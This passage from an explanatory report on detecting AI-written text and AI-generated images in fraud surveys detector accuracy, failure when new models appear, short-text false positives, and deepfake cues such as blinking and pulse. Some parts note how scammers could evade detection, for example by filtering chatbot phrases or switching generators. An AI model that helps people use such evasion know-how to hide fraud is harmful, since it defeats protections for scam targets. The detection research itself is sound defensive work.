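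Scammers could remove many leftovers without reading anything, by having a program reject any page that contains a phrase such as "as an AI language model". If Securelist is right about the MetaMask page, the page's makers already had a program that checked the length of each article, and checking for apologies would have been no harder. A supplier of scam software could add the check once for all its customers. Scammers could also ask the model for cleaner output in the first place. Geng and colleagues needed rewritten abstracts without chatbot commentary for their word counts, so they told the models to return only the revised text.

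Searching for set phrases can miss text that is worded differently, as it did in early spam filters. A check for "as an AI language model" would have missed the introduction in KnowBe4's extortion email, which doesn't mention AI.

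## Statistical traces in machine-written text

A scammer who deletes the chatbot's introduction still sends sentences that the model wrote. A reader may notice nothing unusual in them, but models use some words, punctuation marks and sentence patterns more often than people do, and a program can add up hundreds of these small differences. Journals and conferences already screen submissions with such programs. One of them, Pangram, also works inside Gmail, according to Ren, Raghavan and Garg's *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026).

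Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether these detectors can keep up with new models. One found that the best detectors catch almost all AI text, and the other found that a single new model can make a good detector nearly useless.

### Learning from pairs of texts

To train a detector, developers need texts whose authorship they know. Text from before ChatGPT's release is almost certainly human, and developers can get AI text by asking models for it. But if the human texts were football reports and the AI texts were recipes, the detector would mostly learn to tell football from cooking. Developers therefore pair each human text with an AI text on the same subject. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) also matched the lengths of the two groups so that a detector couldn't use length to tell them apart. Emi and Spero (2024), of Pangram Labs, call the AI counterparts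 "synthetic mirrors". They also repeatedly add texts near the line between the two groups and retrain the detector.

The simplest detectors compare word counts in AI and human text, much as Naive Bayes spam filters compare them in spam and legitimate mail. They score each sentence and average the scores over the whole text.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained a word counter of this kind on scientific abstracts and AI rewrites of them. When they tested it on new rewrites by the same model, it caught a median of 92.9%. A detector based on RoBERTa, a small language model that accounts for word order and context, caught 99.9%.

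Both detectors give each text a score, and a text counts as AI if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Nakajima and Mizuno took 5,000 human abstracts that the detector had not seen in training and set the threshold so that 1% of them, or 50, scored at or above it. This fixes the false positive rate at 1%. The detection rate is then the share of AI texts that reach the threshold.

The 1% applies only to human texts similar to those 5,000. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set one threshold for a mixture of Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews, aiming for 5% false positives. On passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), one detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia texts but only 0.8% of the news. A detector can also learn patterns specific to one collection of texts rather than to AI writing in general. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why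 AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained detectors on two public collections and found that the most useful features differed markedly between them. The detectors did well on texts from the collection they were trained on and much worse on others.

### Chatbots as detectors

Chatbots used to be poor at judging whether AI wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested recent models in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), giving them one text at a time and no web access. On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that AI had written in full, as did Pangram 4.1, a detector trained for this task. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts (0.01%), and Pangram flagged none.

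On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy rose closely in line with the models' general ability, so the progress that improves scammers' writing tools also improves mail providers' detectors.

Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models released between September 2024 and October 2026, and asked Fable 5.2 which company's model had written each one. It named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but correctly named the exact version for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. These companies' models seem to have house styles that persist from one version to the next.

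The detecting models also described these styles. In news articles, GPT hedges claims and omits the comma before "and" in a list. Claude puts spaces around dashes and often ends news articles with a quotation. Gemini uses many adjectives and gives invented people the same few common names. Almost none of these traits are mistakes, and a better model could still have all of them.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words written by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt was a plain request of a few words, the detectors missed 0% to 1% of the passages. These results are strong evidence against the claim that better models must be harder to detect.

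Desai and colleagues' main result has some limits. Many of the datasets were public before the detecting models finished training, so the models may have seen some of the answers. This probably made little difference, since accuracy on 200 stories from after their training was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, but much cheaper competitors did about as well as its product in this study. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. The average document had 751 words, far more than most phishing emails. Human texts that a model had rewritten or polished were harder to detect, and Fable 5.2 recognised only 81% of those in the smaller sample.

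### When a new model appears

Nakajima and Mizuno studied this harder task using 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They had each abstract rewritten by 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba that date from June 2023 to August 2026. They then trained detectors on some versions and tested them on others, always with the threshold set for 1% false positives.

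A detector often has to judge text from a new model before anyone has trained it on that model's output. The researchers simulated this by training the detector only on earlier versions from the same company. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, it still caught at least 85% of the rewrites, with a median of 95.4%, but it nearly failed on the other two.

| Detector trained on | Tested on rewrites by | Detection rate |
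|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 100% |
| OpenAI versions before GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer | Muse-Glimmer | 97.4% |
| Earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 only | Any version from GPT-5 onward | 0.6% at most |
| Qwen2.5 only | Qwen3.8, almost two years newer | 86% |
| Any GPT-5.6 version | GPT-4 | 0.2% at most |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 3.3, from another company | 99.5% |

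A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector can stay accurate through several model updates and then fail after a single release, much as Sullivan saw spam stay stable for long periods and then change suddenly. Models released at about the same time by different companies can resemble each other more than two generations from the same company do.

Loosening the threshold to allow 5% false positives instead of 1% helps only partly. The detectors trained on earlier versions then caught 57.9% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. The simple word counter's detection rate also fell sharply at the same two points, so the problem isn't specific to RoBERTa.

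Detectors can fail on older models too, as the GPT-4 row shows. This matters for fraud because scammers don't always use the latest model. Knowledge cutoffs left on fake cryptocurrency pages show that some kept using text from models with quite old training data. Muse-Glimmer poses a different problem because Meta published the model for anyone to download, so a fraudster can run it privately and no company can cut off access.

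### Measuring the distance between vocabularies

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that a detector fails when the new model prefers different words. To test this, they counted how often each version used each word in its rewrites, and compared the versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

Let *P*(*w*) and *Q*(*w*) be the shares of word *w* in the two versions' texts, and let *M*(*w*) be the average of the two shares. The divergence is

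½ Σ *P*(*w*) log₂[*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂[*Q*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)],

where Σ means adding up the results for all words. Each half measures how far one version is from the average of the two.

Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of only three words.

| | "delve" | "via" | "study" | Divergence from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Minor update | 35% | 15% | 50% | 0.005 |
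| New generation | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.139 |

For the new generation, the average shares are 25%, 25% and 50%. The old model's term is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or 0.139. "Study" adds nothing because both models use it equally often. The new model's term is also 0.139, so the divergence, which is the average of the two terms, is 0.139, almost 30 times that of the minor update. A detector trained to look for "delve" would still work fairly well after the minor update, but would miss much of the new generation's text.

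The real data fit this pattern well. Across all 253 pairs of versions, detection rates tended to be lower where the divergence was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.85 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions on which the detectors failed, also had the vocabulary farthest from that of their nearest predecessor. The correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, since sentence structure and other features of the text may change at the same time. But the divergence could still serve as a warning, because a detector's developer needs only a sample of a new model's text to calculate it and decide whether to test the detector again.

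### The cost of covering every model

One way to cover many models is to run a separate detector for each and flag a text if any detector flags it. With 23 detectors, Nakajima and Mizuno caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but they also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts because each detector added some false positives of its own. If the detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been about 21% (1 − 0.99²³).

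Raising the thresholds solved most of this problem. Together, the detectors then flagged 1.1% of human abstracts and still caught 99.3% of rewrites in the median case, but they missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's. A single detector trained on text from all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included examples of them. Training it on far more examples didn't help.

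Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial version that was current until September 2026. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5, which had defeated the detector trained on its predecessors, to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Pangram 3.3.2 came out nine months after GPT-5 but before Muse-Glimmer, so its developers could have trained it on GPT-5's output but not on Muse-Glimmer's. Release dates don't explain the misses in general, however, because newer models were not significantly harder for Pangram than older ones across the 23 versions.

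Ren and colleagues found that such a gap can last for weeks. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram recognised only 34% of the scientific abstracts they generated with it. The rate rose considerably after an update in May, and Pangram lists better detection of GPT-5.4 and later models among the changes in that series. At around the time of the 34% result, the company had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in text length or in their instructions to the model may explain the discrepancy.

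Ren and colleagues also propose a way to shorten the gap. Their detectors learn from batches of unlabelled incoming texts, which works because texts by the same new model resemble each other. In tests on models missing from the labelled training data, these detectors did about as well as ones trained on text from those models. Mail providers constantly receive such batches, especially when one scam goes out to thousands of people, but no one seems to have tested the approach on scams.

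### Why the two studies differ

The results look contradictory mainly because the tests differ in several ways at once.

| | Desai and colleagues | Nakajima and Mizuno |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | Texts that AI wrote in full | Human texts that AI rewrote |
| Kind of text | Essays, news, fiction, reviews and others | Abstracts from one scientific journal |
| Length | 751 words on average | Models told to stay within 250 words |
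| Pangram version | 4.1 | 3.3.2 |
| Pangram's detection rate | 97% | 20.2% to 93.5%, depending on the model |

Epoch AI's experiment helps to separate these causes because it used Pangram 3.3.2, the same version as Nakajima and Mizuno. Pangram missed none of the 297 AI passages written from a plain request, but it missed 10% when the models imitated a particular author's style. The other two detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, missed 11% and 18% of these imitations. Scientific writing was by far the hardest to detect, with Pangram missing 25% of the scientific imitations but only 1% of the fiction.

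The older version can thus be nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on the task and the kind of text. Scientific abstracts follow strict conventions, which probably leave less room for a model's own style, and a rewrite keeps many of the original's technical terms. The Pangram version may also matter, but nobody seems to have published a test of Pangram 4.1 on the same abstracts, so it is unclear how much of the gap the update closed.

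Fraud can involve using AI to write whole messages or to rewrite existing ones. A scammer who asks for a complete blackmail letter gets text like Desai and colleagues' easy cases. But Hao and colleagues found that attackers mainly used AI to remove errors from their messages and to produce variants, which is closer to rewriting. Detection rates for such messages may therefore be well below 97%.

### Where the traces come from

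A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of mostly human writing. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This second stage, instruction training, appears to produce much of what detectors recognise. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that two commercial detectors scored text from Llama-3-8B as 97–99% likely to be human without instruction training, compared with 17–30% with it. Rewriting tools can also make detectors miss more machine-written text, although the maker of the detector Pangram says that version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common tools, according to The Decoder.

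These traces reflect a model's style, so they don't fade steadily as models improve, and they can change suddenly when a company trains a new generation of models differently.

Statistical traces can also pass from one company's models to another's. Fable 5.2 and two other models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with Anthropic's accusation that the makers of both models had trained them on Claude's output. If so, a detector that can identify Claude's traces may also detect text from some models it has never encountered, but an investigator can't reliably use it to determine which model a scammer used.

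### When human writing changes

People's writing changes too, which can make detectors wrongly flag it as AI even if AI text stays the same. Researchers can't easily measure this effect today because they can no longer be sure that a person wrote a recent text. Ren and colleagues therefore used writing from before chatbots. They trained a detector on scientific abstracts from 2010 and AI versions of them, then tested it on single sentences from later years.

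The detector's false positive rate almost doubled, from 14.1% on human sentences from 2010 to 26.6% on those from 2020, although practically nobody was writing abstracts with AI in 2020. A widely used word-counting method, which estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection, attributed to AI 2.3% of the sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020.

These error rates are high because single sentences contain little evidence and the researchers hadn't set the threshold for a low false positive rate. Large commercial detectors seem to handle the drift better so far. For abstracts from 2025, Pangram's estimate of AI use was close to that of a method designed to adjust for it. But the problem is likely to grow, because most certified human text dates from before 2023 and people now pick up words from the AI text they read. A developer can easily produce more AI text, but has to pay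 people for new human text and check that they wrote it themselves.

Drift can also distort estimates of how common AI text is. A simple correction for a detector's errors is

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

Suppose a detector flags 30% of messages, catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. The true share of AI text is then (30 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 32%. If the 2% was measured on old messages and the rate for current human writing is really 10%, the true share is (30 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 25%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction for their web figures. They took false positive rates partly from pages published before 2022, but allowed the rates to differ between kinds of pages and to change later.

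### Why short messages are hard

Many scam texts are only 10 or 20 words long, which gives a detector little data. A common type of detector scores each token and averages the scores. An average over a few tokens varies much more than an average over many, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than a thousand to give 70% heads. The typical variation in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the text's length.

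Janga and Zhan calculated how text length affects false positives. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human texts that are 200 tokens long. That threshold is 2.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) above the average human score. At 50 tokens, scores vary twice as much, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human texts exceed it.

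Results were similar for Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens, it flagged 29% of 10-token human texts. Another detector, which used only one model's predictions, gave human text lower scores on average as texts got shorter, so it flagged just 1% of short human texts but also missed nearly all the AI text.

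Setting a separate threshold for each text length brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. Binoculars then caught 59% of AI texts at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10 tokens, so a flag on a 10-token message would only about double the odds that AI had written it. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector give no verdict when a text is too short, rather than a guess that looks as reliable as any other.

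Detectors trained on large collections can do better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram made almost no errors even on passages of 50 words or fewer. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a detector of Kazakh text wrongly flagged 5.6% of 50-word human texts when its threshold was set on full passages. When the threshold was set on 50-word texts, the detector wrongly flagged 1.5% and still caught 79.4% of the AI excerpts.

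Pangram's staff are cautious about short texts. Masrour, a founding engineer at the company, says one reason for a minimum of 50 words is that "delve" means little without the words around it. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*, set the minimum for that version at 75. According to Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, the product works best on texts of more than a couple of hundred words that aren't formulaic. The texts phishers most often imitate are delivery notices, invoices and password warnings, which are short and formulaic.

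### What a perfect detector would say about fraud

Even a detector without these problems couldn't establish fraud, because honest people use AI too. Its likelihood ratio would depend only on how often fraudsters and honest senders write with AI, which varies with the kind of fraud.

AI wrote at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise that Barracuda caught in April 2025. Nobody seems to have measured the share for honest business email. If it were 25%, flagging a message as AI-written would about double the odds that it was spam rather than honest email, but would multiply the odds that it was business email compromise by only 0.56 (14% divided by 25%), making that kind of fraud a less likely explanation for the message.

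The 14% is a minimum and has probably grown since, so the real ratio may now be above 1. But honest use is growing too, which lowers the ratio.

AI writing is stronger evidence of fraud in places where honest people seldom use it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 it appeared on 27.5% of pages from the websites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small local businesses, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most prominent sites. If half of all fake pages contain AI text, the ratio would be about 1.8 for a page that claims to belong to a hairdresser and 4.3 for one that claims to belong to a large, well-known institution. Both are far below the ratio of 30 for the invented tell at the beginning, and even with that tell most flagged messages were honest.

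## Visible flaws in fake faces and photographs

The statistical traces in machine-written text are hard to see without a program, but anyone who knew to look could see that people in early fake videos hardly ever blinked. Researchers described this flaw in June 2018, and by the following year people in newer fakes were blinking. Other visible mistakes, such as extra fingers, have since become rare too. People still recognise most AI portraits in some experiments, but in others they do little better than guess.

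### Eyes that stayed open

The flaw came from software for making "deepfakes", named after a Reddit account that began posting face-swapped pornography in late 2017. The software replaces the face in a real video with an artificial version of someone else's and keeps the original expressions. It has to learn the new face from many pictures of that person.

*In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) traced the missing blinks to the software's training photographs. People blink about 17 times a minute on average, a figure from the paper reported in The Register's *The eyes have it*. Each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, so a photograph taken at a random moment has only about a 7.5% chance of catching one. People also tend not to post pictures of themselves with their eyes closed. The software therefore had very few closed eyes to learn from.

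The researchers built a program to count blinks in four steps:

1. It finds the face in each frame, marks points such as the corners of the eyes, and turns and scales the face so that the eyes are level.
2. It cuts out the area around the eyes.
3. A neural network examines each cut-out, and a second network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, estimates the probability that the eye is closed. The memory helps because an eye that has just blinked will probably stay open for the next few frames.
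4. The program counts a blink when this probability rises above 0.5 for fewer than seven frames, or about a quarter of a second.

On test videos with 32 blinks, the program scored 0.99 for recognising closed eyes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test how well it recognised fakes, Li and colleagues made a face-swapped version of each of 49 interview and presentation clips. The program counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the originals and 3.4 in the fakes.

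The difference is large, but the clips were only about ten seconds long. Someone who blinks ten times a minute, the rate the researchers treated as normal, blinks 1.7 times in ten seconds on average. If blinks came at random, about 19% of that person's ten-second clips would contain no blinks, compared with about one in 22,000 one-minute clips. A short clip without a blink was therefore weak evidence of a fake even in 2018.

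It is harder to say when missing blinks stopped giving fakes away. Li and colleagues had warned that skilled forgers could add blinks, and in a 2018 article for The Conversation Lyu explained that they could do this by including pictures of closed eyes in the training data or by training on video. In October 2018, Schneier on Security's *Detecting Fake Videos* still quoted a press account that listed "creepily ever-open eyes" among the signs of a fake. In a 2019 article that The Good Men Project republished, Lyu wrote that the latest generation of deepfakes had adapted. The change therefore took about a year and a half at most. A news explainer, *What is a deepfake?*, claims that blinking fakes appeared as soon as the research did, but it gives no example.

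The flaw didn't disappear everywhere at once. In testimony to a US congressional committee that September, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) still named a lack of realistic blinking as something detectors could look for. Some fakes may have blinked at the wrong rate or unnaturally, and some forgers were probably still using old software. The University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society* (2023) described mismatched blinking as a problem that generators had fixed. Counting blinks in fakes from successive years would show how fast the flaw faded, but nobody seems to have done this.

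Lyu told Congress that forgers can adjust their software whenever someone publishes a new detection method. That may have happened here, but training on video, which contains plenty of blinks, would have solved the problem even if no forger had read the paper.

### A pulse that nobody added

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs some of the light that falls on the skin, so the skin changes colour very slightly with each beat. People can't see this, but a program can detect it by averaging the skin's colour in each frame of a video and looking for a regular rhythm. Telehealth services use this method, called remote photoplethysmography, to measure a patient's pulse through a webcam.

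Researchers have used pulse detection to look for deepfakes since at least 2020, according to Popular Science's *Scientists warn deepfakes are about to become undetectable*. They assumed that only a real face has a measurable pulse.

Peter Eisert and colleagues at the Humboldt University of Berlin tested this assumption on newer fakes, as Dijkstra (2025) reports in *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask*. The researchers filmed people while an electrocardiogram recorded their heartbeats. Their detector could estimate the pulse to within two or three beats a minute from only ten seconds of video. They then swapped faces between the videos to make 32 deepfakes, and the detector found a pulse in those too, usually a very realistic one.

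The pulse came from the person in the original video. When the software copied that person's facial movements onto the new face, it also copied the tiny changes in skin colour. Popular Science notes that older tools couldn't do this, and that it isn't clear exactly how the newer ones do.

Eisert points out that a forger could also add a pulse on purpose, but nobody had tried to here. The software had become better at copying its source, including the source's heartbeat, so keeping the detection method secret would not have protected this tell.

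All 32 fakes were made from videos of real people, so the experiment doesn't show whether a video generated from a written description alone would have a realistic pulse. A missing pulse may therefore still be a reason for suspicion, but detecting a pulse is now only weak evidence that a video is real.

Eisert's group proposes measuring how blood flow varies across the face and over time. Their fakes had a plausible pulse overall, but these local variations weren't realistic. This is a finer capability-gap error, and software that copies skin colour even more precisely could also remove it by accident. Local differences are smaller than the overall pulse, so they are probably harder to measure in the compressed video people send each other.

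### Why experiments on photographs disagree

Fake still images also used to contain obvious mistakes. *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Quebec research institute Mila, lists nonsensical lettering, extra fingers or teeth, and distorted eyes, and reports that the latest models have mostly stopped making these mistakes. It also says that people detect only half of the fakes from modern models, though other experiments have found much higher detection rates.

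In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 participants tried to tell real pictures of men and women from AI-generated ones. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Participants judged 20 images at a time from a set of 120. The real ones came from a large web collection. To make the fakes, Pavão gave the captions of real photographs to the image generator Midjourney v7, ran each caption several times and kept the most realistic results.

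Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, started with 70 real portraits from Flickr. They showed each one to ChatGPT-4o and to Google's Gemini 2.5, which works with the image generator Imagen 3. Each system described the photograph in writing, then made a new portrait from that description. The 1,664 participants were right 85% of the time when judging whether portraits were real or AI-generated.

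A third experiment compared older and newer generators. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on portraits by five generators and showed each person fakes from only one. Average accuracy on single images ranged from 57% to 89% across generators.

| | Fakes | How the researchers chose them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Midjourney v7, 2025 | The most realistic of several attempts | 54% |
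| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, 2025 | A copy of each real portrait by each system | 85% |
| Guo and colleagues | Five generators, 2020 to 2025 | Unretouched output | 57% to 89% |

Selection probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows. Pavão writes that many of the discarded images still looked artificial, and defends the selection by arguing that people who share AI portraits also pick the best ones. This applies to fraudsters too. If 70% of a generator's images had a visible flaw, a fraudster who made ten would have a 97% chance of getting at least one that didn't. The Australian researchers who removed images with obvious flaws found that ordinary people did only slightly better than chance.

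The participants also matter, but they can't explain the gap alone. Pavão recruited largely through personal and professional contacts, who were probably more familiar with AI than most people, and they still did badly. Kim and Kim's volunteers were mostly young. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same data in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* and found that accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. If each of the five age groups had counted equally, the average would have been about 79%. People using phones also did slightly worse than those using computers.

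Recognition rates differed by generator even within one experiment. In Kim and Kim's study, phone users recognised 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits but only 80% of those by ChatGPT-4o.

### When newer fakes are easier to spot

Surprisingly, images from the oldest generator were the hardest to detect in the comparison by Guo and colleagues. The table shows average accuracy on single images before and after a short lesson. Some people received a general lesson on all five generators, and others received one on the generator they were tested on.

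| Generator | Year | General lesson: before and after | Specific lesson: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 56.5%, 67.6% | 58.0%, 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65.3%, 72.0% | 65.1%, 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72.8%, 77.3% | 70.0%, 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 88.0%, 81.2% | 89.4%, 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 75.1%, 75.7% | 82.0%, 93.9% |

The newer generators made fewer mistakes but had a more noticeable style. Five annotators listed the flaws in 100 images from each generator. The next table shows how often some of these flaws occurred. "High" means more than half of the images, "medium" means 21% to 50%, and "low" means 1% to 20%. The percentages for glasses and earrings are based only on portraits that include them.

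| Flaw | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | GRAM-HD | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses that differ left and right | High | High | High | None | None |
| Earrings that differ left and right | High | High | High | Medium | None |
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | Low | Medium | Medium | None | None |
| Hair that merges with the skin | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Overly perfect, idealised look | None | None | None | High | High |

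The first four rows are capability-gap errors, and GPT-5 had almost eliminated them. The last row is a style trace. An idealised portrait contains no error like an odd pair of glasses, but a viewer can notice its look at a glance, whereas finding a mismatched earring takes a careful search. StyleGAN3's skin often contained tiny oval or diamond patterns that people could recognise only after magnifying the image.

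This evidence doesn't establish that fakes in general are becoming easier to recognise. Each annotator worked on a single generator, so some of the differences in the second table may be differences between annotators, although one researcher reviewed all the labels. The real photographs also came from a Flickr collection commonly used to train StyleGAN, so StyleGAN's fakes may have resembled them in framing and lighting more closely than the newer generators' fakes did. A fraudster can also avoid the polished look by asking for a badly lit snapshot or choosing another generator.

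### What people look for, and whether lessons help

Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 52 fake images to 100 people and asked them to click on the places that looked artificial. When people clicked on a human figure, they mostly chose the face or hands. The participants knew every image was fake, so their clicks show where people look for flaws but not whether looking there helps them tell fakes from real photographs.

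Kim and Kim's data allow a better test, because participants reported which signs they had used. Nearly 69% mentioned a painting-like appearance, 65% texture, 49% a feeling or intuition, and 43% the eyes. In the later analysis, which adjusted for age, sex and device, participants who used texture did 3.8 percentage points better than those who didn't. No other visual sign was linked to better performance, and people who relied on the eyes or on garbled text did worse. Those two signs were once reliable, so some participants may have been following outdated advice, though the data can't confirm this.

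Guo and colleagues' lessons improved accuracy in most cases, but people judging Stable Diffusion images did worse after the general lesson, a five-minute video with ten practice questions. They had already been catching more than 90% of the fakes, and after the lesson they wrongly flagged more of the real photographs. The general lesson also increased false positives in the StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 groups. Real people sometimes have uneven collars or smooth skin, so a long list of suspicious features gives viewers more reasons to doubt genuine photographs.

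The specific lessons were shorter, worked better and did not significantly increase false positives. But they are less practical, because someone who receives a suspicious profile picture rarely knows which generator made it.

Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test without seeing the lesson again. Their accuracy had not fallen significantly, which suggests that they remembered what they had learned. But the fakes came from the same generators as before, so the follow-up doesn't show how useful the lesson would be once fraudsters switch to newer ones.

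### Chatbots as judges of photographs

Kim and colleagues tested 19 chatbots that can examine images. They showed each one 198 of the portraits from the earlier experiment, one at a time, after the same four practice examples that people had seen. In June 2026 the best models did about as well as adults in their twenties and thirties. Among five models released the following month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, clearly above the 88.5% scored by people in their twenties.

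Average accuracy doesn't show how differently the models fail. The table shows the share of fakes each judge caught and the share of real photographs it wrongly flagged. The last column is a calculation for a website where 1% of the portraits are fake.

| Judge | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged | Share of flagged portraits that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 20–69 | 84.7% | 14.3% | 6% |
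| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5 caught every fake, but it also flagged more than a fifth of the real photographs, so its flags on such a website would be less reliable than an average adult's. GPT-5.6 Sol would do far better, but its 1.5% false positive rate is based on a single mistake on 66 real photographs, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

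The models' answers were also unstable. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different practice examples, and on average about a quarter of a model's answers changed at least once over six rounds. Some of the changes were random, since the OpenAI models often gave different answers to identical requests. Averaged over the five new sets of examples, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both still scored about 92%.

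The models' reasons were a poor guide to whether a portrait was real. The most common reason was that the skin was too smooth. When the portrait was fake, answers that gave this reason were 24 percentage points more accurate than usual, but when it was real they were 78 points less accurate. A model that had judged a portrait to be fake tended to describe it as too smooth, whether it was or not. A bank employee who reads such an explanation shouldn't treat it as evidence separate from the model's verdict.

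The comparison favours the models in one respect, since they may have encountered some of the images in training. The portraits date from July 2025 and the best-performing models from a year later, and the images had been public since August 2025. The real Flickr photographs also belong to a well-known public collection.

### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

Like text detectors, specialised image detectors have difficulty when new generators replace old ones. Mila's researchers trained one type of detector on three collections of images and tested each version on real and fake pictures from social media. The versions trained on two older collections recognised almost none of the fakes made by modern generators. The version trained on OpenFake, the group's own collection of 3 million real images and 1 million fakes by recent models, did very well.

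All versions of the detector had the same design, so the older ones failed because of their training examples. The new images still contained something to detect. According to Mila, the updated version picks up tiny traces that generators leave when they produce or enlarge an image. The group also runs a public website where people try to fool the detector, and every fake that succeeds becomes a new training example. Hotmail's volunteers did a similar job for spam filters.

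*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) found the same weakness with artworks. The researchers trained five detectors on human paintings and imitations by two older image models, then tested them on 10,000 imitations by a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The detectors missed many of the new images, though they still mistook few human paintings for AI images. Thakur and colleagues point out that someone making fakes can evade a detector just by switching to a newer generator, without knowing anything about the detector.

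A low false positive rate can hide this kind of failure. A platform that monitors only complaints from honest users will not notice when its detector stops catching fakes.

Newer generators aren't always harder to detect. Poletti and colleagues trained four detectors on images by Midjourney 5.2, DALL-E 2 and two versions of SDXL. They report F1 scores, which fall both when a detector misses fakes and when it flags real images. The detectors scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 on DALL-E 3, which is newer than DALL-E 2, but only 75 to 90 on GLIDE, an older model. Neither generator's images were in the training data. As with text, a detector's success seems to depend more on how closely a generator's output resembles the training examples than on the generator's age.

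### Is the contest unwinnable?

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, argue that detectors will probably lose in the end. The argument rests on a short proof. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a real photograph looks like *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that a generated one does. Let *r* be the share of all images that are real and *f* the share that are fake. For every possible image, the best detector chooses whichever is larger, *r* × *p*(*x*) or *f* × *q*(*x*). Its accuracy is therefore

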